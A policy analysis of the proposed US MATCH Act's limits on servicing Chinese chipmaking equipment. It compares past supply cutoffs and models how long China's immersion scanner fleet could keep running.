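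A separate, broader provision of the April bill calls for allies to adopt "countrywide controls" on equipment that China cannot yet make in comparable quality and volume, including all immersion scanners. As the bill defines them, these controls include a policy of denial for servicing, except at existing foreign-owned fabs. If allies adopted these controls in full, ASML would have to stop servicing immersion scanners at every Chinese-owned fab, including those that make chips for cars and washing machines.

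This breadth is a weakness for an AI agreement. An agreement would presumably limit particular kinds of chip, and a government that withheld servicing from every Chinese-owned fab would have little left to offer the fabs that complied as a reward.

The June amendment is narrower. It drops Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of owners, although it would still cover any of their fabs in China that make advanced chips. It also drops the clauses about past ownership and joint ventures. But it asks officials to look more closely at components, including electrostatic chucks, light sources for DUV scanners, power generators, optics and lasers. If officials decide not to list one of these, they have to tell Congress why. Chinese fabs depend on a few foreign suppliers for most of these parts.

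### Deadlines for allies and the fallback

The bill gives allies time to adopt the controls themselves before the United States tries to impose them. Under the April version, US officials would begin talks immediately, produce a list of equipment and fabs within 60 days, and brief Congress on the talks within 90 days. Within 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls, or name those that had not.

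Any friendly country that makes covered equipment or components would count as a supplier. Germany would probably count because of Zeiss and TRUMPF, so Dutch and Japanese cooperation might not be enough.

If a country failed to comply, the United States would claim jurisdiction over covered equipment exported from that country, bar exports from there to covered fabs, and require a licence for servicing in those fabs. The April bill allows officials to do this in two ways. They could apply a foreign direct product rule to the finished machine, without the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan have had since 2024. Or they could restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with American components. For example, the United States could let Cymer supply lasers to ASML only if ASML agreed not to put them in scanners for China.

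According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States could fine ASML or Tokyo Electron, seize their assets or cut them off from American technology if they continued servicing. Losing that technology would be extremely serious for ASML, which cannot build EUV scanners without light sources from Cymer. It would also hurt American chipmakers such as Intel, which need those scanners, so the threat is more believable as a way to obtain compliance than as something the United States would want to carry out.

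Once an ally adopted the controls, US officials could lift their own for exports from that country. If they later concluded that the ally had weakened its policy, they would have to restore the US controls within 60 days. The June version specifically counts lenient licensing as weakening the controls. Otherwise, a government could keep strict rules on paper while approving almost every application.

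### From a ban to a licence

The April and June texts differ most on how easily a toolmaker could get permission and how long allies would have.

| Provision | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing in covered fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Export policy that allies must match | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
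| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest deadline with the extension | 240 days | 300 days |
| Expiry of the law | After five years | After five years |

The June text leaves some doubt about how officials would judge servicing applications. It sets no policy of denial for them, but it requires an annual certification that the United States and its allies review them "under the same standard". This requirement immediately follows a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports, so it could mean either that every country must treat servicing applications alike or that servicing must meet the same strict test as exports.

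The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By then, supporters were trying to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence legislation (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The effort gained ground in November, when House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was moving towards limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

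House and Senate leaders then agreed to include all three bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported on 4 December that negotiators had softened the servicing provisions (*الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*). Companies such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines, but would not face an outright ban. The United States would also have to negotiate with its main allies before imposing controls on their companies. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the allies' deadline as 150 days.

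The reported compromise therefore combines the April bill's deadline with something close to the June amendment's treatment of servicing. It could still amount to a near-ban if officials refused most applications, or it could allow a good deal of servicing, especially if the White House wanted better relations with China.

The difference between a policy of denial and a working licence system matters for verification as well as enforcement. Officials would learn very little from a policy of denial, because a company has no reason to apply for a licence it cannot get. Under a working licence system, ASML would have to tell them what it wanted to repair and where. Over a few years, they could use the applications to work out which fabs were using their scanners most heavily. But only the United States would hold this information, and China would probably see the system as espionage unless it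 had agreed to it.

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 7 December 2026, when The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was making a last-minute trip to try to stop it. Germany, France and three other EU countries had backed the Dutch position a week earlier, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Congress still had to pass the final defence bill, which it has done every year for more than half a century. If the president signed it at the end of December with the 150-day deadline intact, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 to adopt their own controls.

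## What happened when servicing or supplies were cut off?

American toolmakers left the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018. In 2022, they withdrew from other advanced Chinese fabs, and Western suppliers left Russia. The results varied widely. Jinhua stalled for years, while YMTC, which lost the same American toolmakers, now runs its fabs almost at full capacity.

Because fabs seldom publish how many wafers they process, much of the evidence comes from profits, market shares and analysts' forecasts. These can change for reasons unrelated to servicing, especially in memory chips, where prices swing sharply.

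### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua was founded in 2016 to make DRAM. By autumn 2018 it had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. Its deadline for starting full production, at 60,000 wafers a month, was only months away. Its partner, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker UMC, was developing the manufacturing process. The American memory maker Micron accused both companies of stealing its technology.

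On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. DatacenterDynamics quoted the department as saying that Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of capacity and that this threatened American suppliers. The department wanted to act before the fab reached mass production.

The toolmakers left Fujian Jinhua almost at once. According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018), Applied Materials' staff packed up on the day of the announcement, and KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers. ASML followed within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *长鑫"同辈"，福建晋华的命运令人唏嘘* (2026), adds that Lam and Applied Materials cut off phone calls and emails, and that suppliers held back machines Jinhua had already ordered. IBM, whose software managed production in the fab, also broke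 off contact on the day of the announcement. UMC suspended the partnership two days later.

Jinhua still received some supplies. The Beijing toolmaker Naura continued to ship products and trucks still delivered chemicals, while Jinhua looked for equipment in Japan and South Korea. But the industry association SEMI listed the project as on hold in December 2018. In early 2019 the Financial Times, in a report carried by BusinessDay, said that Jinhua would have to stop production by March because it was running out of imported materials. By then more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home.

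If that forecast was right, the pilot line could run for four or five months after the toolmakers left before a shortage of materials would stop it. Nobody reported a machine breakdown.

Jinhua eventually recovered. In November 2022, *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers were helping to restart the plant and refit it to make logic chips. Two years later, *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* (Han) named Jinhua among the Chinese companies expanding production of DDR4, an older type of DRAM. Huxiu's commentary puts the stoppage at nearly six years and current output at 40,000 wafers a month, with 60,000 planned for 2026. That would meet Jinhua's original target about eight years late.

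It is hard to say how much of this delay was due to the loss of servicing. Jinhua lost its machines, its materials and UMC, which was designing its process, in the same week. In early November US prosecutors also charged Jinhua with conspiring to steal trade secrets (a US court cleared it in February 2024), and a US official later told the Financial Times that Taiwanese engineers seemed afraid of the legal risk of working there. The memory market was also slowing. UMC's departure may well have mattered most, because a fab can't make DRAM without a working process, even if its machines are perfectly maintained.

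### YMTC

YMTC, which makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, had much longer than Jinhua to prepare. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Nikkei Asia report that YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. By 2022 YMTC had a working fab in Wuhan and a chip with 232 layers of memory cells, which put it level with the market leaders.

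Chinese chipmakers lost several kinds of help within days of the US rules of 7 October 2022. Han and Ke, in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*, date the start of the withdrawal by Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to 12 October. The companies pulled out dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to their machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. Tech Wire Asia (2022) reported that Lam could no longer complete deliveries it had already begun. According to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022), YMTC also allowed core employees with US citizenship to resign, some of whom had reportedly been key to its progress. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List in December.

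ASML seems to have kept providing at least some service in China. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that ASML's employees could no longer assist YMTC. Benzinga reported only that ASML had told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the new law. This narrower account fits the rules better, and ASML's other engineers could presumably continue working.

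YMTC had also tried to buy every machine and spare part it could in the weeks before the cutoff. One person told Bloomberg that the company could probably keep some production lines running on stockpiled components (*US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, Bloomberg report in TTNews). At the time, nobody outside YMTC knew whether its own engineers could service the American machines.

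Analysts had originally forecast that YMTC's output, measured in bits of memory, would grow by 60% in 2023, according to TimesTech. Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted YMTC May Soon Be Forced to Abandon 3D NAND* reports that TrendForce cut its forecast to 18% growth after the October rules and to a 7% fall after the Entity List decision. TrendForce (2022) thought YMTC might have to go back to older, flat memory chips or switch to simple logic chips, but YMTC did neither.

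YMTC's expansion did suffer, however. In 2020 it had started building a second factory meant to triple its capacity. Communications Today reported that the company's rise stalled after the American engineers left, and that the delays forced it to cut jobs. A source told the South China Morning Post that YMTC also cancelled up to 70% of its orders from Naura, a Chinese supplier, in the four months after the October rules. A new production line needs every type of machine, so a fab that cannot get some of them has little use for the rest.

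The existing fab's troubles in 2023 probably had more to do with the market. YMTC lost about 19.2 billion yuan that year. It also wrote down its inventory by about 11.35 billion yuan, according to Caijing's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026). Companies write down inventory when they expect to sell it for less than it cost, which suggests that YMTC was still making chips but could not sell them at a good price. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut their investment in NAND sharply during the same slump. YMTC also blames the industry cycle in its share prospectus, according to Wallstreetcn's *长存控股闯关IPO*, but a company trying to sell shares has a reason to prefer that explanation.

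YMTC made its first annual profit in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned 33.4 billion yuan and used 98% of its NAND capacity. Most of that profit came from the AI boom, which pushed YMTC's average selling price 173% above its 2025 level, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. The company's size is therefore better evidence of a recovery than its profit. Its share of the NAND market reached about 14% in the second quarter of 2026, level with Japan's Kioxia, according to it-daily's *YMTC Aims to Become the World's Largest NAND Manufacturer*. It has finished a new fab this year and plans two more, according to a source cited in Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. It is still much smaller than the leader, Samsung. China Daily gives YMTC's capacity in mid-2025 as 140,000 wafers a month, against about 410,000 for Samsung.

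The cutoff may have had a more lasting effect on YMTC's technology. YMTC's chips went from 64 layers in 2019 to 232 in 2022. Four years later, its most advanced chips in production have 267 layers, according to Huxiu's *长江存储IPO，会是"王者归来"序章吗* (2026), or 294, according to it-daily. Layers get harder to add as the stack grows, so some slowdown was likely anyway, but Huxiu also blames the controls for interrupting YMTC's progress.

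YMTC recovered partly by buying from Chinese toolmakers. TechNode (2024) reported that by September 2024 it had shifted towards AMEC, Naura and Piotech, but still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam. It helped that YMTC makes NAND, where progress depends mainly on depositing, etching and bonding layers, the steps in which Chinese toolmakers are strongest, and does not require EUV. YMTC's prospectus still warns that trade policy could disrupt purchases of key machines and spare parts, but ranks this below the risks of heavy investment and falling prices.

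### SMIC

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is the most useful contrast because it lost much of its American support while Dutch and Japanese companies could still service its machines. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but at first barred it only from items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. After the United States tightened the rules in October 2022, KLA stopped servicing advanced production lines in China and Lam removed its American engineers from the country, according to S&P Global.

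SMIC went on to make 7-nanometre chips in large numbers, including Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor and Ascend 910B AI chip. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, report that SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for the Ascend's main component by October 2024. They date SMIC's main 7-nanometre process to 2023, five years after TSMC's.

SMIC had already learned much of what it needed. In July 2022, before the American engineers left, analysts found that it was shipping a simpler 7-nanometre chip for mining cryptocurrency, so it had developed at least the first version of the process while it could still get American help on site. CSIS's industry sources said that toolmakers in China installed and repaired machines, and sometimes also researched advanced processes for their customers.

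The American cutoff also had loopholes. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One was on the Entity List, but the other could import many American machines because it officially made only older chips. American toolmakers could also supply some machines from their factories in Malaysia and Singapore if no US persons took part. CSIS reports that Chinese customers began to demand that suppliers remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States.

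SMIC and other Chinese fabs also had time to stockpile. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM both said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less, because they were still working through the equipment and spare parts they had rushed to buy.

SMIC made progress, but Patel and colleagues cite rumours that it had to discard a large share of its most complex chips, and they believe its advanced fabs would lose money without state subsidies. At least some of this is due to SMIC's lack of EUV machines, so lost servicing can't be the only cause.

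SMIC's case is good evidence that the United States alone can't stop an experienced fab if US allies keep working there and the controls have gaps. It is weaker evidence that Dutch and Japanese servicing was the deciding factor, because nobody has withdrawn that servicing.

### Russian chipmakers

After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a broader coalition of the United States, the EU and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and related technology to Russia. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, still kept producing simple chips for bank cards and transport passes.

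Mikron's technology is old, mostly at 90 nanometres and above. Older machines tolerate imperfect servicing better than newer ones, and a large second-hand market supplies parts for them. Engineers can also help from abroad. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia.

Russian companies that designed more advanced processors did much worse, because they relied on TSMC, which stopped making their chips, and no Russian fab could take over. This was a cutoff of chips, so we can learn little from it about cutting off servicing. No reliable public figures show how much Mikron's output or quality changed. The Russian case mainly suggests that even a wide coalition will struggle to shut down an old fab.

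### Japan's controls on materials for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three materials:

- photoresist, mainly the kind for EUV
- hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning
- fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible screens

Japan cited security concerns. South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

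Japan restricted the exports without banning them. It ended bulk permits and required a separate licence for each contract, which could take up to 90 days. The change still cut Japan's recorded exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea to zero in August. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist that month and gradually licensed more.

Samsung and SK Hynix reported no halt in chip production. They used their stocks and looked for other suppliers. Samsung reportedly bought EUV photoresist from a Belgian venture part-owned by the Japanese company JSR. Korean companies such as Soulbrain and SK Materials expanded production of hydrogen fluoride, and South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and most of it still came from Japan years later. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023 as relations improved.

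Japan's controls never stopped a South Korean fab, but customers reacted quickly, and Japan permanently lost much of its hydrogen fluoride business in the country. A government that threatens to withhold a consumable therefore risks weakening its position even if it never carries out the threat, although the risk is smaller for products that are harder to copy. The controls don't show how long a fab can survive without photoresist, because licences began to arrive before stocks ran out.

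### Russian airlines

Airliners are a better comparison for a large installed base. Like chipmaking machines, they need certified parts, regular maintenance and technical support from a few manufacturers. In March 2022 Boeing and Airbus cut off all three to Russian airlines, which had several hundred of their aircraft.

Most of Russia's airline fleet kept flying. The airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 105 million in 2023, and were back to roughly the 2021 level by 2024. Some of the initial drop happened because Western countries closed their airspace and Russia shut airports near Ukraine, not because of maintenance problems.

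Reuters reported in August 2022 that Russian airlines had begun to strip some aircraft, including a nearly new Airbus A350, for parts to repair others. The Russian government had advised them to do this so that most of the foreign fleet could fly until at least 2025. Reuters later found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries such as Tajikistan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Aeroflot also sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for repairs.

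The newest aircraft were the most vulnerable. By 2024 the Russian airline S7 had grounded much of its Airbus A320neo-family fleet because it could not get the Pratt & Whitney engines overhauled. Airlines around the world had trouble with these engines, but S7, unlike the others, could not send them to approved workshops.

Chinese fabs could copy some of this, for example by stripping one scanner to repair another or buying parts through third countries. But an aircraft part usually fits hundreds of similar planes, and airlines worldwide keep stocks of it. Far fewer companies own immersion scanners, so smugglers would have fewer places to buy parts and investigators would have fewer sales to trace. A scanner also has to place patterns to within about a nanometre, so a used part that makes it slightly less accurate could ruin a large share of the chips.

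### New fabs and working fabs

The clearest difference in the chip cases is between new fabs and working ones. Jinhua had little stock, no revenue from mass production and a process its partner was still developing. It also needed toolmakers to install and adjust most of its future machines. YMTC and SMIC already had trained engineers, proven processes and money for spare parts.

When the American engineers left YMTC, its existing fab kept running but its second factory stalled. This suggests that a service cutoff can limit future capacity more reliably than it can reduce current output, although the slump in memory prices would have slowed the new factory anyway.

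A full cutoff of lithography servicing would put the most pressure on a modern fab, but there seems to be no public record of one at a large working fab. ASML left Jinhua before mass production began, and it could keep servicing scanners at YMTC and SMIC. Russia's fabs are small and old.

| Case | What suppliers withdrew | What continued | What happened to output | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
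| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | American and Dutch servicing, machines, UMC's process development | Chinese equipment, some chemicals | Stalled for about four to six years; now 40,000 wafers a month | Loss of UMC, criminal charges, weak memory market |
| YMTC, 2022 | American servicing, machines and staff | Some ASML support, stockpiled parts, Chinese equipment | Existing fab kept running; expansion stalled, then resumed | Memory slump, then AI boom |
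| SMIC, 2020 and 2022 | Much American servicing and equipment | Dutch and Japanese servicing, some American machines | Made 7-nanometre chips in volume from 2023 | Earlier American help, gaps in the controls, subsidies |
| Russian chipmakers, 2022 | Western and Japanese equipment and support | Old machines, second-hand parts | Simple chips continued; no reliable output figures | Old technology that is easier to maintain |
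| South Korean fabs, 2019 | Fast, predictable supplies of three Japanese materials | Stocks, licensed shipments, other suppliers | No reported halt | Japan never imposed a full ban |
| Russian airlines, 2022 | Boeing and Airbus parts and support | Indirect imports, stripped aircraft, foreign repairs | Passenger numbers recovered by 2024; some newer aircraft grounded | Closed airspace and airports, worldwide engine faults |

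## How long could a fab keep running without its suppliers?

No past cutoff has left a large working fab without any servicing for its scanners, so every estimate of how long a fab could run that way is a forecast. The forecasts range from about a year to indefinitely. Most come from people who either want a cutoff or would lose money from one.

### The competing estimates

One of the shortest estimates comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). CNAS says that ASML's machines need a maintenance visit about every six months, and predicts that a cutoff would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners "in just a year". The six-month figure comes from one unnamed expert in semiconductor manufacturing, and CNAS doesn't explain how it got from six months to a year.

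Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) give the same six-month interval in the American Enterprise Institute report *The Lithography Loophole*. They add that China's machines could keep running indefinitely if ASML continued to service them. The two think tanks may have taken the six-month figure from the same source, so their agreement is weak evidence for it.

Even if the figure is right, it measures how often ASML's engineers visit. A scanner might run longer than that without them, because some of their work is preventive and the fab's own staff could do some of it. Still, six months is a plausible interval for a busy scanner, since a recent Cymer laser needs a new chamber about every ten months and other parts wear too.

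FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, expects a slower decline. Its *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) predicts that the bill could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years", but offers no calculation. The prediction also combines the end of servicing with tighter limits on new machines, and obsolete machines can still print chips.

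Chris McGuire, who worked on US export controls at the White House, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML's servicing. He did not say how soon the machines would stop.

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to be inoperable within a year but, unlike them, it thinks parts would be a bigger problem than labour. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers for their work in China, though ASML sends some specialists from abroad, and toolmakers often use local subcontractors. If the companies left, these local workers would still be there and could do the same work for higher pay. ChinaTalk admits that nobody really knows how a parts shortage would play out.

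ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, is the most confident that the machines would keep running. At an event in November 2026, he said that if ASML left, someone else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand. *光刻机巨头* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports him adding that this had already happened to other toolmakers, whose Chinese customers kept their fabs running. YMTC's experience after the American engineers left is consistent with this. But American toolmakers mainly supply etching, deposition and inspection machines, and a fab has fewer alternatives for a scanner. Fouquet also has a large commercial interest in the question. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on immersion sales and servicing in China would reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15%.

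| Source | Estimate after a cutoff | Grounds | Position on a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Fleet significantly degraded in a year | One expert's six-month maintenance interval | In favour |
| FDD Action | Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years | None given | In favour |
| McGuire | Machines probably could not keep operating; no date | Experience of export-control policy | In favour |
| ChinaTalk | Fabs would not stop suddenly; parts would run short | Interviews in industry and government | Depends on how much the US lead matters |
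| Fouquet, quoted by Guancha | Others would service the machines at once | What happened to other toolmakers' machines | Against |

When the Dutch government was reportedly preparing to let ASML's service licences lapse at the end of 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that a ban might leave ASML's advanced DUV machines in Chinese fabs inoperable in 2025, a date that should already have passed.

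The scanners were still working at the end of 2025, but the ban was never imposed, so this is not evidence against the forecast. In November 2025, McGuire testified that engineers from allied companies were still on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. A year later, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) described ASML as still under contract to service machines in China.

### A model of a shrinking fleet

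A simple model helps show what these people disagree about. Suppose a group of fabs has N scanners and S spare parts, and each scanner averages λ irreplaceable failures a year. A failure is irreplaceable if fixing it requires replacing a part that the fab cannot repair, make or buy during the cutoff.

The fleet uses Nλ parts a year, so the stock lasts

T = S / (Nλ) years.

After that, each irreplaceable failure stops a scanner for good. The more scanners are left, the more of them fail, so the number still working after a further t years is

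N(t) = N × e^(−λt).

The fabs can slow this decline by stripping broken scanners for parts. If each retired scanner supplies enough parts for k repairs, the fleet loses only one scanner for every 1 + k failures:

N(t) = N × e^(−λt/(1+k)).

If a fab has 100 scanners and 200 spare parts, and each scanner has two failures a year that need a part the fab can't replace, the spares will last one year. After that, half the scanners will be out of service within about four months if the fab doesn't strip retired scanners for parts. If it does, and each retired scanner supplies parts for three repairs, losing half the scanners will take about 17 months from when the spares run out.

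Two failures a year matches CNAS's six-month interval between visits if we make the harsh assumption that every visit needs a part the fab can't get. If the fab can solve half of these problems itself, λ falls to 1, so the spares last twice as long and the decline is half as fast. The table varies only λ, with 100 scanners and 200 spares throughout.

| Irreplaceable failures per scanner per year | Stock lasts | Half the fleet gone, without stripping | Half the fleet gone, with three repairs from each retired scanner |
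|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1.3 years after the cutoff | 2.4 years after the cutoff |
| 1 | 2 years | 2.7 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 5.4 years | 9.5 years |

The model can therefore support either CNAS or Fouquet, depending on which plausible numbers are used. Nobody has published a value of λ for a Chinese fab, and the fabs may not know it, because they have never had to find out which ASML parts they could do without.

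The model treats all parts as interchangeable, which they aren't. Suppose each of the 100 scanners needs 1.2 laser chambers a year, while one scanner in ten needs a new wafer stage each year. The fabs have stocked 190 chambers and 10 stages. The stages run out after a year, but the fleet then shrinks by only about 10% a year. The chambers run out after about 19 months, and the fleet then halves roughly every six months. A government planning a cutoff would therefore get the quickest results by withholding parts that wear out often, even if parts that are replaced less often are much harder to copy.

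The model also assumes that parts fail at random, but laser chambers wear out with use. If a fab fitted new ones just before a cutoff, few would fail for most of a year, and then many would fail at around the same time. The fab could postpone these failures by using its scanners less.

Stripping works best when machines break down for different reasons. A scanner with a broken stage can be stripped for its laser, lenses and sensors. But if every scanner stops because its laser chamber is worn out, none has a good chamber, and k for that part is close to zero.

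### Why yield may fall before the machines stop

A scanner can keep running long after it becomes too inaccurate for advanced chips. Huxiu points out that even a slight drift reduces yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Multiple patterning compounds the losses.

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen layers are so fine that an immersion scanner has to expose them two, three or four times. At three exposures each, that makes 36 exposures in which alignment is critical. If each has a probability p of being accurate enough on a given chip, and the errors are independent, the share of chips that survive all of them is

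Y = p³⁶.

If p falls from 99.5% to 98%, the share of chips that survive falls from about 83% to 48%. This slight decline in each exposure reduces the fab's output of good chips by more than two-fifths, though an outside observer might still see every scanner in use. If half the scanners had also stopped, the fab would be making only about 29% as many good chips as before.

Real errors aren't independent, and fabs can correct some of them. Engineers measure the alignment after an exposure, and if it is poor they can strip the photoresist and print the layer again before etching. This saves the wafer but takes up scanner time. They can also keep their best scanners for the critical layers and move worn ones to coarser work. Production of AI chips would therefore decline more gradually than the formula suggests, and production of chips with larger features might hardly decline.

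SMIC has little room for further losses on its most advanced chips. Fedasiuk and Torres report yields as low as 20% for its 5-nanometre process and costs 40–50% above those of TSMC's equivalent. Chinese buyers have accepted such costs so far because they cannot get enough foreign chips.

### How many scanners AI chips need

If China lost half its scanners, its production of AI chips could fall by less than half, because the government could reserve the best machines and the remaining parts for AI chips instead of cutting production of every kind of chip equally. Making the AI chips would not require many machines.

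According to Fedasiuk and Torres, Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its AI chips. If SMIC gets only 20 good dies from each wafer, it needs 80,000 wafers, which take 8 million exposures at about 100 per wafer. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical limit for one immersion scanner at 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. If real scanners manage half of that, about seven would be enough.

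The Chinese fleet is far larger. Huxiu relays an estimate that China had imported about 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026, although some of these may no longer work. In the model, with λ = 2 and no stripping, a fleet of 343 would take almost two years after its stock of parts ran out to shrink to seven scanners, about 2% of its original size. If parts stripped from each retired scanner allowed three repairs, it would take nearly eight years.

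These numbers are rough, and AI chips surely need more than seven scanners. Scanners sit in particular fabs and are set up for particular products. A fab also needs spare capacity in case one stops, and the high-bandwidth memory for AI chips takes up scanners at other companies. But even if the true number were five times higher, AI chips would need only about a tenth of the fleet. Withholding parts from the scanners that make every other product would still badly hurt an economy that needs chips for cars, phones and factories.

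A cutoff would therefore be unlikely to eliminate Chinese production of AI chips, but it could limit growth, as the American withdrawal seems to have done at YMTC. Chinese AI developers want far more computing power than 1.6 million dies can provide, and a fab that is stripping scanners for parts to keep running cannot add production lines.

### Stocks of machines, parts and photoresist

Chinese fabs have bought many more scanners than they needed to replace old ones. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese fabs "aggressively acquiring" advanced DUV equipment that the rules barred only certain Chinese companies from buying. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese customers took about 90 of the 129 ArF immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. If so, they bought over a quarter of the 343 that year.

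A surplus scanner is also the best source of spare parts, since it contains every part, including those that nobody sells separately. About 270 of the 343 scanners are one model, the NXT:1980i. Only 22 are the more advanced NXT:2050i and six are the NXT:2100i, while the remaining 45 or so are the NXT:1970i or older. Most of China's scanners could therefore supply parts for most of the others, if their owners agreed to share or the government forced them to, but far fewer could supply parts for the newest models.

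There are no public figures for how many spare parts are stored in China. In the model with λ = 2, a fleet of 343 machines would need 686 irreplaceable parts for each year of normal operation, and these would have to match the parts that fail.

Materials may run out sooner. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Photoresist ages in storage, so a fab can't stockpile ten years' worth. If Japan stopped supplying it as part of a cutoff, fabs might have to cut production while their scanners were still in good order. Jinhua, similarly, reportedly expected to run out of imported materials first. A cutoff that covered only servicing and spare parts would not have this effect.

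### Local engineers and unofficial parts

Chinese fabs have begun to maintain and improve ASML's machines without the company's help. *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a Financial Times report that SMIC and other companies have been fitting new wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems. Some came from scanners that other owners had dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

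These fabs wanted better performance than ASML may legally provide, because current rules let it do basic maintenance but restrict upgrades. If independent engineers can install a better stage and make the scanner align layers more accurately, they can presumably also replace a broken stage, so λ is probably lower than we would estimate by counting ASML's service visits.

However, part of this trade depends on sellers abroad, and a wide coalition could restrict them. ChinaTalk describes another source of parts that would be harder to cut off: companies that copy them from leaked designs. A bracket or a valve is easier to copy this way than a lens.

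Chinese engineers have also made progress with software. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that helps DUV scanners with multiple patterning. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese engineers kept building their own software for making 7-nanometre chips on older ASML machines.

Huxiu reports that Chinese fabs can handle some daily maintenance but still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules and diagnose complex faults. Chinese engineers also reportedly damaged an ASML DUV machine while taking it apart to learn how to copy it, and had to ask ASML for help, according to TrendForce (2025), which was relaying an article in The National Interest. That story rests on unnamed sources. Dismantling a scanner to copy it is harder than routine maintenance, but a fab that stripped scanners for parts would have to do something similar repeatedly.

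Engineers would also be scarce. CNAS argues that China has a limited number of top lithography engineers and would have to divide them between maintaining old machines and developing new ones. That could be true even if the engineers stayed, as ChinaTalk says they would, because the same people can't do both jobs.

### Chinese light sources

A Chinese laser that worked in ASML's scanners would extend how long they could run without foreign suppliers more than almost any other Chinese-made part. Beijing RSLaser makes light sources for DUV lithography, and ChinaTalk suggests that they could replace those from Cymer and Gigaphoton.

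In the earlier example with chambers and stages, each scanner had 1.3 failures a year of parts that could not be replaced, and lasers accounted for 1.2 of them. If RSLaser could supply complete lasers and the parts to maintain them, the rate would fall to 0.1 a year. A fleet with no spare stages would then take about seven years to lose half its scanners, instead of six months.

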